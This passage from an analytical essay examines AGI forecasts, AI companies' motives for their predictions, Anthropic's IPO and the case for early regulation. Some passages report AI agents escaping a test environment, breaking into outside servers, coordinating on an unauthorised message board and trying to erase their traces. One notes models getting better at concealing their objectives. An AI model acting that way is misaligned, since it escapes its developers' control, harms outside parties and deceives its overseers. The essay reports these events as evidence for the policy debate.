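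Davidson distinguishes between AI taking over AI research and what happens afterwards. Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop, and whether it accelerates depends on how large each improvement is compared with the one before. In a hypothetical example, if a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 8%, then 6.4%, and so on, the improvements shrink and add up to about 50%. If the 10% instead leads to 12%, then 14.4%, the improvements grow until something else stops them. Davidson regards the METR report as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that the loop will then accelerate.

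Better judgment could ease the shortage of computing, because a researcher who chooses the right experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one throughout, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline. A model that needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20 hours has a multiplier of 2.

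Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of the models' final results, however, doubled every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. At these rates, the multiplier would grow sixteenfold in a year, while the quality of results would less than double. Models are improving much faster at matching an expert's result with fewer resources than at surpassing it.

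Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI system to check 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas, and none contained a component that was absent from the published literature. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either, so the result is weak evidence for sceptics who argue that AI only recombines what people have found. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

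The tasks are tidier than most research because models could check their progress with a fast, accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of an older and a newer model both fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that AI performs worse on messy work but is improving at it about as fast as on tidy work.

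They then put their faster trend into AI Futures Project's model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgment improves as fast in research that uses thousands of chips as in research that uses one.

Waiting time is harder to remove than a shortage of chips. A larger data centre can run more experiments at once, but experiments that depend on earlier results still have to run in order. A model that could predict results accurately would make many of them unnecessary. So far this skill has improved steadily rather than explosively. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction, and that on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

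### Whether the trend leads to AGI

Even if horizons keep doubling, METR's chart doesn't show at what point AI becomes general. METR rejects the claim that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could automate every job, because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. A model could also do a year's worth of programming and still score zero for long-term memory on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability test.

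In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judged that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition. He acknowledged that the definition leaves out most jobs, since computer work is only part of them. He found the model's remaining weaknesses hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

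Progress in software could extend to other fields in two ways. One is that other fields follow the same trend with a delay. METR has found exponential growth in several fields but expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. How fast a field improves matters more than how far behind it is. A field 100 times behind software that improves at the same rate will reach today's software horizon in about two years, and one 1,000 times behind will take three. But if the horizon in the field 100 times behind doubles only every 14 months, it will take almost eight years.

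The other way is for AI to become so good at AI research that it solves the remaining problems itself. *AI 2027* relies on this feedback loop to get from programming to AGI so quickly. Even if such an AI found an algorithm that could learn a nurse's or a manager's work from few examples, it would still need those examples, and for many jobs they exist only in workplaces that have not recorded them.

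### What would show who is right

METR's next time-horizon estimates may not do much to show whether progress is faster than the historical rate. If the current horizon is one working week, a doubling time of 3.6 months implies a horizon of about ten weeks by November 2027, while the historical rate implies a little over three. An estimate as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6 could be consistent with both.

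Repeating Epoch AI's test would be more informative. If the near date is right, models should meet the employee standard on many of the tasks during 2027, including those that call for new ideas. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view implies that models will keep solving famous mathematics problems but still need someone to choose the question and fix the report. Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher, tried to automate his own job in February 2026. AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

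Comparing the doubling times of OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons with those of benchmark horizons could show whether real work is a fixed distance behind the benchmarks or falling further back. If internal horizons also start to double every four months, Naam's 33-fold gap will amount to a delay of less than two years. The comparison would be fair only if the companies kept the mix of tasks the same, or at least reported how it changed.

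If the feedback loop is strong, Anthropic's rate of progress should rise well above twice the historical rate during 2027 without a matching jump in its supply of chips. If the rate stays near twice the historical rate while the models keep improving, something other than labour is limiting research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that METR had seen no such bottleneck by October 2026. Outsiders will be able to tell which is happening only if METR can repeat its assessment and Anthropic lets it publish more of the evidence.

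## What companies gain from their predictions

Outsiders see only the evidence that AI companies release, so how far to trust a company's predicted date for AGI depends partly on what the company gains by giving it. A company can also benefit from giving a distant or vague date, or from offering reassurance, though critics often assume that companies gain only by predicting that AGI will arrive soon.

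### Which way each interest pushes

Raising money is the most obvious reason to predict AGI soon, because investors value profits more the sooner they arrive. If an investor discounts future money at 10% a year, $100 billion of profit is worth about $62 billion today if it comes in five years and $24 billion if it comes in fifteen. Anthropic depends heavily on such expectations. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the document that the company filed before selling shares to the public, and puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. The company had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $16.8 billion in the latest quarter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that before the sale the company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

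A predicted date can also be too near to help with fundraising. A company that promises AGI within a year will soon have to explain to the same investors why it has not arrived. A prediction of three to five years is more convenient because it is near enough to raise the value of the shares but cannot be checked until after they are sold.

Recruiting also encourages companies to predict that AGI will arrive soon, because researchers who expect it soon want to work at the companies building it. Warnings of danger can attract recruits too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. But warnings can also drive staff away. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry over safety concerns. He warned on X that AI's own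 developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*.

The predictions have a mixed effect on sales. A customer who expects AGI in two years might buy an AI product now so that staff learn to use it, or might refuse a long contract because something much better is coming. Banks mostly want software that works and will not embarrass them. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for financial firms on 10 September, and the next day Altman discussed with Fortune whether anyone could control more powerful AI, which probably did not help OpenAI sell the product.

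A company that wants to influence the law can use almost any predicted date for AGI, and which date suits it depends on the law it wants. A prediction of AGI in two years supports a demand for safety rules, but also a demand that regulators stay out of the way while American companies race China. A prediction of AGI in thirty years supports leaving the industry alone.

Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to issue broad, undated warnings rather than specific ones. A company wants to warn investors about every danger so that none of them can accuse it of hiding one. But it also wants to avoid admitting that a particular product is likely to cause a particular harm, because an injured person's lawyer could quote the admission.

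Wanting a reputation for candour should encourage companies to give accurate dates with honest probabilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic considers Amodei's reputation important enough to list among the risks to its business. But nobody can check in 2026 whether a forecast for 2030 is right, so for several years a company can benefit as much from seeming candid as from being candid. A frightening statement can seem candid merely because it sounds bad for business.

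### Who gains from doubt

Companies that sell today's software do better if customers expect gradual change. When Nadella denied that AGI was close, Microsoft also stood to lose rights if a panel verified that it had been achieved. Nvidia sells more chips if AI companies expect to need them, but it loses sales if fear of powerful AI leads governments to tighten export controls. It does best if AGI seems impressive and harmless, and Huang's cheerful announcement that AGI had already arrived fits that interest.

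A company that is behind gains if customers think the leaders' models are overhyped, or if a law holds the leaders back while the company catches up. Investors profit from enthusiasm if they own AI shares and from doubt if they have bet against them.

Critics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to found a start-up pursuing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors think language models will never reach human level. Critics who have said for years that progress is about to stall would be embarrassed to be wrong. On the other side, groups that campaign for AI safety attract more attention and donations when AGI seems close. Disqualifying everyone with an interest would exclude almost everyone who knows the subject.

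### The essays and the prospectus

In 2026 Amodei wrote for the public and for investors within a few months, which makes it possible to compare what each audience heard.

In June, Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share sales. The notice was a few sentences long and contained no prediction about AI. It cited the SEC rule that lets a company disclose basic facts about a planned offering. Amodei's tone was less restrained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month. He wrote that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" and compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

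The SEC still had the draft when Amodei published a more alarming essay in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also worried about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

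Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October. Nolan found that Anthropic used it to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. The warnings Nolan quoted included no date or probability, although Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

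Mowshowitz thought that the prospectus played down the danger "quite a lot". In his reading, it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated misaligned AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and was meant to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The warnings were long, but much of their length probably reflects how lawyers now write these documents. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology few people see as a threat to humanity's survival, ran to 50,400.

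The prospectus and the essays differ most over recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the prospectus says the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. Five weeks later, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible, because a company can feel forced to do what its rivals are free to do and still want a law that stops everyone. But a lawmaker who read only the essay would have had little idea how much Anthropic's business depended on what Amodei wanted to limit.

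Despite the warnings, investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares on 19 November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026) reported that the company's value passed $2 trillion during the first day of trading but ended the day at about $1.75 trillion.

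Investors could believe the warnings and still hold Anthropic's shares. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) called AI "not an ordinary technology risk", and extinction is an unusual risk for investors because it would make every other investment as worthless as Anthropic's shares. A belief that there is a 10% chance of extinction is therefore no reason to sell the shares and buy government bonds.

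### What investors can sue over

US law protects investors most strongly against falsehoods in a prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or was misleading because it left out a fact. They do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them. If the falsehood is in an essay or an interview, investors usually have to rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which requires them to show that whoever made the statement intended to deceive or was reckless.

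It is harder for investors to sue over a wrong prediction than over a false statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a securities registration statement is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Suppose a company tells investors that it believes AGI is two years away, while its own researchers have concluded in internal memos that it is at least fifteen. Investors who lose money could sue and use the memos as evidence. If the researchers had agreed with the two-year estimate, the investors would have a much weaker case.

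| Where a company leader speaks | What the law mainly punishes | What it mostly leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Essay or podcast, before the company is listed | Deceiving people who buy its shares | Sincere mistakes and vague claims |
| Testimony to Congress | Knowing lies | Forecasts that the speaker believes |
| Prospectus | Important false or missing facts, even without intent | Excessive warnings, and sincere opinions with a fair basis |
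| Essay or podcast, once the company is listed | Deceiving the market | Forecasts that come with meaningful warnings |

The prospectus is therefore decent evidence against the most cynical theory, that Anthropic's leaders privately think rapid progress towards powerful AI is a fiction. If they did, they would have taken a serious legal risk by basing a business plan on progress they didn't believe in. But the law does little to correct honest errors and nothing to discourage companies from exaggerating danger. An investor who paid less because of a frightening warning has no loss to sue over if the danger never appears.

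The law also doesn't protect everyone who relies on a prediction. If a legislature passes a bad law because a chief executive gave it the wrong date for artificial general intelligence, the people harmed by that law can't sue as investors. Altman also faces less risk of being sued by investors than Amodei now does, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on a public market, where thousands of people could lose money because of what he said.

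### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it governs. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

When regulation favors large companies, it usually does so by imposing the same cost on every company, whatever its size. Suppose a law requires safety tests costing $20 million a year. That would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. If the law covers only companies that build frontier models and the start-up doesn't build them, the start-up pays nothing, and the argument that the law favors large companies is much weaker.

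Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf's best example is Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He asks who would pay them, and says that if they earned a fifth of what the staff around them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company, but if the company's backers paid them as much as its staff, they would not be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

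Sacks and Karpf both accuse AI companies of trying to capture regulation, but Sacks wants fewer rules, while Karpf wants the government to write and enforce them without following the industry's lead. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, is closer to Karpf. He calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, and he would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A lawmaker who accepts the accusation therefore still has to decide whether to regulate.

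Some of Amodei's positions are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A firm that wanted a comfortable law would normally ask for pre-emption, which would replace many state laws with one federal law, and for protection from lawsuits if it complied. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei rejects both, writing that states "should be free to go further in most areas" and that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. He gives up little by taking these positions while Congress has no bill to vote on, so what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for when a real bill appears will be better evidence.

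The proposed speed limit is harder to interpret. It would restrict the activity at the centre of Anthropic's business plan, which seems to go against the company's interests, but a rule that slows every company can benefit the one that is ahead. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, while Mowshowitz thought in October that it had struggled against OpenAI over the summer. If the leader keeps changing, the companies cannot be sure which of them a speed limit would favour.

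The accusation that AI companies use their predictions to win favorable regulation is also very weak evidence of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, because a company can lobby for rules that benefit it and still make a correct prediction.

### Whether the costly acts were costly

Anyone can say that AI is dangerous or that AGI is near. An act is better evidence of sincerity if someone insincere would lose too much by doing it. As examples, defenders of the companies cite OpenAI's decision to put off selling shares to the public and Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run, both in the autumn of 2026.

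OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June. On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised time to go public, and that the offering would not happen in 2026. The delay could have been expensive. Analysts had argued in June that going first might be decisive because investors might not want to buy into two huge AI offerings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic went first and raised a record sum.

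But Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI didn't "feel pressure" to list, and the company had long said it was in no hurry. Staying private spared OpenAI from having to publish a prospectus or face lawsuits from new shareholders in a year when its agents had attacked outside systems. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes Altman as saying he was "happy" to work on safety as a private company.

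*Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) states in its headline that the markets were not to blame for the delay. That may be right, but "everything happening with safety" would be a reason to wait even for someone who cared only about the share price, since frightened investors pay less. The delay also did not slow OpenAI's research. It shows some willingness to wait for money, but nobody outside the company can estimate how much waiting cost.

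Anthropic's postponement at least affected the technology. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident had caused it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects.

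The staff's pay is a trivial cost. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. A hundred people at that salary cost $40 million a year, about five hours of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. The work they would otherwise have done on the next model matters more.

A rough upper estimate of the lost revenue is much larger. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. If all of that growth came from new models, and every future model arrived six weeks late, revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower than without the delays, or $2.6 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level. The true loss is probably far lower, because Anthropic can sell access to its current models in the meantime and use the spare chips to run them. It may also make up some of the lost time, and safer models may sell better.

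The decision was easier because Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when the announcement could no longer reduce the $81 billion it had raised. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November, since large projects often start late for ordinary reasons. Still, the six-week delay is a small exception to Mowshowitz's conclusion, based on the prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

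A company gives up much less to its rivals by supporting a slowdown that applies to every company than by delaying alone. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails on the day of his second essay. Asking for a shared restriction is therefore weaker evidence than accepting even a short delay alone.

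Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it had less choice than it seemed. The clearest case is its dispute with the Pentagon, in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic later warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lose it customers. Because the refusal hurt Anthropic, it makes the company's other statements of principle more believable, but not its predictions of AGI, since someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have refused for the same reasons.

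Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The remark compares him fairly with Altman, but cancelling the share offering alone would not have made any model safer. Delaying training for longer would have been a better test of how worried Amodei was.

### Belief without deception

People can sincerely hold a biased belief. Suppose a survey found that 90% of an AI company's staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 40% of the public. A gap like this could arise in several ways.

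Company staff may simply know more than outsiders, because they use the strongest models every day and can see unreleased results. Todd also found that the public has been too cautious in its predictions about AI before.

But people who expect great things of AI are also more likely to apply to an AI company. If 40% of possible recruits expected the discovery, as 40% of the general public do, and these believers were 13.5 times as likely as the others to join, 90% of the staff would be believers even if nobody learned anything after joining. People with the right technical skills are probably already more optimistic than the public. If 70% of them were believers, they would need to be only about four times as likely to join. That is plausible, because few people would devote their careers to a technology that they expected to disappoint.

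Working at the company can strengthen the belief. Staff spend their days with people who share it, and many own shares that are worth more if it is true. Those who stop believing it may leave. Coxon kept his fears after he gave up his job, which is slight evidence that money and company loyalty do not fully explain the belief.

A company could separate these effects by asking new employees the same question on their first day and again two years later. If 90% already held the view when they arrived, they didn't get it from what they saw inside the company. If only 60% did, either the evidence or the company's culture changed the minds of others, and it would help to know what those who had left by then believed.

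### What a motive does to the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a motive should matter. It works with odds, so a 30% chance becomes odds of 3 to 7:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and then hears a chief executive predict that it will. The executive's company needs money, so the executive would be quite likely to make the prediction even if it were false. Suppose the chance of making it is 90% if AGI will arrive within five years and 60% if it won't. The prediction is then 1.5 times as likely if it is true, so the lawmaker's odds rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, a probability of about 39%.

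Now suppose the company does something expensive. It would have a 50% chance of doing this if the claim were true, but only a 10% chance if it were false. The act is five times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds are multiplied by five to 15 to 7, and belief in the claim rises to about 68%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why it matters so much whether an act was really expensive.

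A strong enough motive makes a statement worthless as evidence. If there is a 90% chance that the executive would predict AGI within five years whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the lawmaker's estimate should stay at 30%. The prediction would count against the claim only if the executive were less likely to make it when it was true. This could happen if a company with real evidence of AGI kept quiet to hide its lead from rivals. But a need for money does not have that effect, so critics who show that a chief executive profits from a prediction have given a reason to ignore it, but not to believe the opposite.

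Several executives saying the same thing provide less evidence than it seems. Three independent statements, each 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would raise confidence in the claim from 30% to 59%. But if the three executives are raising money from the same investors and reading the same charts, the second and third statements might add almost nothing to the first.

Even proof that an executive sincerely believes a prediction is limited evidence that the prediction is true. Suppose people in that job would have a 90% chance of believing it if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false. The ratio is 1.5, the same as for the executive's statement, so a lawmaker who is certain of the executive's sincerity should still put the probability that the prediction is true no higher than 39%. To go higher, the lawmaker needs evidence that does not depend on the executive's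 judgement, such as tests that outsiders can repeat.

By this standard, OpenAI's postponed share offering should hardly change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive, because the company had good reasons to wait whether AGI was three years away or thirty. Anthropic's delay deserves somewhat more weight. Amodei said in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, and a company that saw this happening would be more likely to slow down than one that did not. But a ratio of five would be far too high, because the delay was only six weeks and was useful to Anthropic's reputation.

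## The argument that a near date calls for regulation now

Company leaders' predictions are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, but lawmakers do not have to believe a date to act on it. The case for early regulation needs only a serious chance that the date is right:

1. Very capable AI may arrive within a few years.
2. It could do grave harm.
3. Laws take years to write and enforce.
4. Rules made after the AI arrives may come too late.
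5. Governments should therefore start work now.

### Objections to each step

People who doubt that very capable AI is near can cite the missed predictions, or the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median date is 2050. Supporters of early regulation reply that their argument only requires that such AI may be near. The same experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and AI Futures Project estimates a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts before 2028. Few forecasters put the chance at zero, so the dispute is about how large a chance would justify regulating now.

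Others doubt that AI will do grave harm, since it has not yet caused a catastrophe. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Even Amodei, who treats the incident as a warning, conceded that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The agents' behaviour is more worrying than the damage. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents worked together, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and tried to erase the traces. This is good evidence that agents can act together in ways their developer did not intend, but weaker evidence of grave harm, which would take more capable agents that behave no better.

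Researchers disagree about the danger as widely as about dates. In a 2023 survey, 38% of them saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most therefore thought the chance was below 10%. The 38% figure appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence.

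Congress can sometimes legislate quickly. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it gave new powers to the FBI, which already existed. An agency that tests frontier models needs specialists, secure computers and reliable tests, which Congress could not create in 45 days. Existing law may also go further than AI companies suggest. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who says the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. But the FTC mostly acts after a company has deceived or harmed someone, and it has no general power to make companies test a model before they use it.

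Learning from accidents has often worked well. In 1958, Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed all 128 people on board. Lawmakers who wait for an accident know which danger they are dealing with, but waiting works only if the first accident is survivable and there is time to act before the next one. A thief who steals a dangerous model can copy it, and if AI speeds up AI research, a far more capable system might follow the first serious warning within months. Carson, who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, wants Congress to set rules while the incidents "are still warnings".

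If accepted, this argument makes it hard to defend doing nothing, but it does not establish which law to pass. "Start work" could mean anything from hiring a few experts to banning frontier models.

### How long the EU's AI Act took

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large legislature can take even when nothing goes badly wrong:

| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
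| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and member states agree on the main terms | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for companies that release new general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply | 75 |

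The Commission can now demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Getting from a proposal to these powers took five years and three months. In June 2026 Amodei said that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier, and now wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

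Both sides can use this history. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which have since become the centre of the debate, so people who distrust early regulation can say that the Commission started early and still missed the main subject. But negotiators were able to settle the main terms of such rules about a year after ChatGPT appeared because a bill was already moving through the institutions. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT to start work and had again taken 63 months, its powers would have begun in early 2028.

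About half of the 63 months came after negotiators had reached a deal. The EU chose that delay so that companies could prepare and the Commission could recruit staff and work out detailed guidance. A legislature in a hurry could shorten the delay, but it might then have rules that nobody is ready to enforce.

California was much faster. State lawmakers introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety practices. But it requires much less of companies than the EU's law does, and California had already spent most of 2024 on a stricter bill that the governor vetoed.

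The table below takes three forecasts of AGI or something close to it and counts back to the latest month in which a legislature could start and still have its law working by the median date:

| Forecast | Median date | Latest start at the EU's pace | Latest start at California's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | November 2028 | August 2023 | November 2027 |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | February 2033 | November 2027 | February 2032 |
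| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | About 2045 | About 2049 |

If Kokotajlo is right, a legislature that works at the EU's pace needed to start more than three years ago to have a law ready in time. The experts' answers put the chance that AGI arrives before 2045 somewhere between 20% and 40%. If it did, a legislature that had treated their median date as a deadline and waited almost two decades, until 2045, would have no law ready.

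### How likely arrival has to be

A simple rule from decision theory shows how large a chance justifies acting early. Let p be the chance that very capable AI arrives before a government that waits could have rules ready. C is the cost of early regulation that turns out to be needless, and D is the cost of having no rules when the AI arrives. To keep the sum simple, the right choice costs nothing:

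| | AI arrives | AI does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate early | 0 | C |
| Wait | D | 0 |

On average, waiting costs p × D and regulating early costs (1 − p) × C. Regulating early is therefore cheaper when:

p > C ÷ (C + D)

If lacking necessary rules would do 20 times as much harm as having needless ones, then C is 1, D is 20 and the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. D can be an expected loss, so a 10% chance of a disaster that does 200 times as much harm as needless rules also gives a D of 20.

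The threshold changes a great deal with the stakes:

| Cost of missing rules (D), if needless rules cost 1 | Chance of arrival that justifies early regulation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

Disagreement about the stakes can matter more than disagreement about the date. Suppose one lawmaker thinks there is a 10% chance of arrival and another thinks there is a 60% chance. If both believe that D is 20, both should want to regulate early, despite their disagreement about the date. But if both think the chance is 10%, and one believes that D is 20 while the other believes it is 5, only the first should want to regulate early.

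The probability in the formula should be the chance that AI arrives after a law begun now would take effect but before one begun later would. If AI arrives before even the early law is ready, starting early will not have helped much.

Anna and Ben, the two invented forecasters who shared a median of 2036, illustrate this. Suppose a government can start work at the end of 2026 on a law that takes five years to come into effect, or wait two years. The law would take effect at the end of 2031 or the end of 2033, so the choice matters if AGI arrives in 2032 or 2033. Anna gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 but about 3% for each of those two years, so her p is 6%. Ben gives it a 5% chance by the end of 2029. If he spreads his next 45% evenly over the seven years to 2036, his p is about 13%. Ben therefore has the stronger reason to start the law now, even though he thinks AGI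 is less likely to arrive by the end of 2029.

Anna should prefer a faster law. A law that took two years, if started now, would be in force at the end of 2028 instead of 2030, and her p would rise to 13%. Someone who expects AGI very soon should therefore care more about how quickly a law can take effect than about starting a slow one. These figures leave out that a late law can still be useful by governing the models that come after the first dangerous one.

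### Weaknesses of the rule

Nobody has measured C or D. Delay can be deadly. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If AI can cure most major diseases as soon as Amodei expects, a needless law that delayed the cures by a year could lead to millions of deaths, which would make C enormous. Someone who fears extinction can make D enormous instead. If D is 10,000 and C is 1, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and people following the rule would take precautions against almost any disaster that someone can imagine. Anyone using the rule should therefore say where their numbers came from and show how the answer changes with different ones.

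A bad law can also last longer than lawmakers planned. Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It then made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two until 2020. If C is 1 for a needless AI law that lasts two years, it might be 5 for one that lasts ten. With D still at 20, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%.

Early rules may also fail to prevent the harm. If they would prevent only a fraction e of it, the condition becomes:

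p > C ÷ (C + e × D)

With C at 1, D at 20 and rules that prevent a quarter of the harm, the threshold is 17%. If the law also lasts ten years, the threshold rises to 50%. These two plausible corrections raise the threshold tenfold, and at 50% the date again matters a great deal.

Amodei has given a reason to expect a low e. In a footnote to his June essay, he wrote that when Anthropic commits itself to a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, it is very likely that 95% of the effort will go to requirements that hardly matter and that the list will omit some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own list much more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

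The rule also assumes that early regulation does no harm if the AI arrives. But a law could do harm by making safety staff work on the wrong danger, or by convincing the public that the real danger is under control when it isn't.

### Amodei's essays, from testing to pacing

Amodei published three essays on AI policy between June and November 2026, and he asked for more regulation in each. In June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer". He warned that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a full "country of geniuses", his phrase for powerful AI, in the several years that Congress can take to act.

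But he had suspected for years that AI would soon transform policy, and until 2026 he had mostly supported transparency laws. These require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that would produce evidence for more precise rules later.

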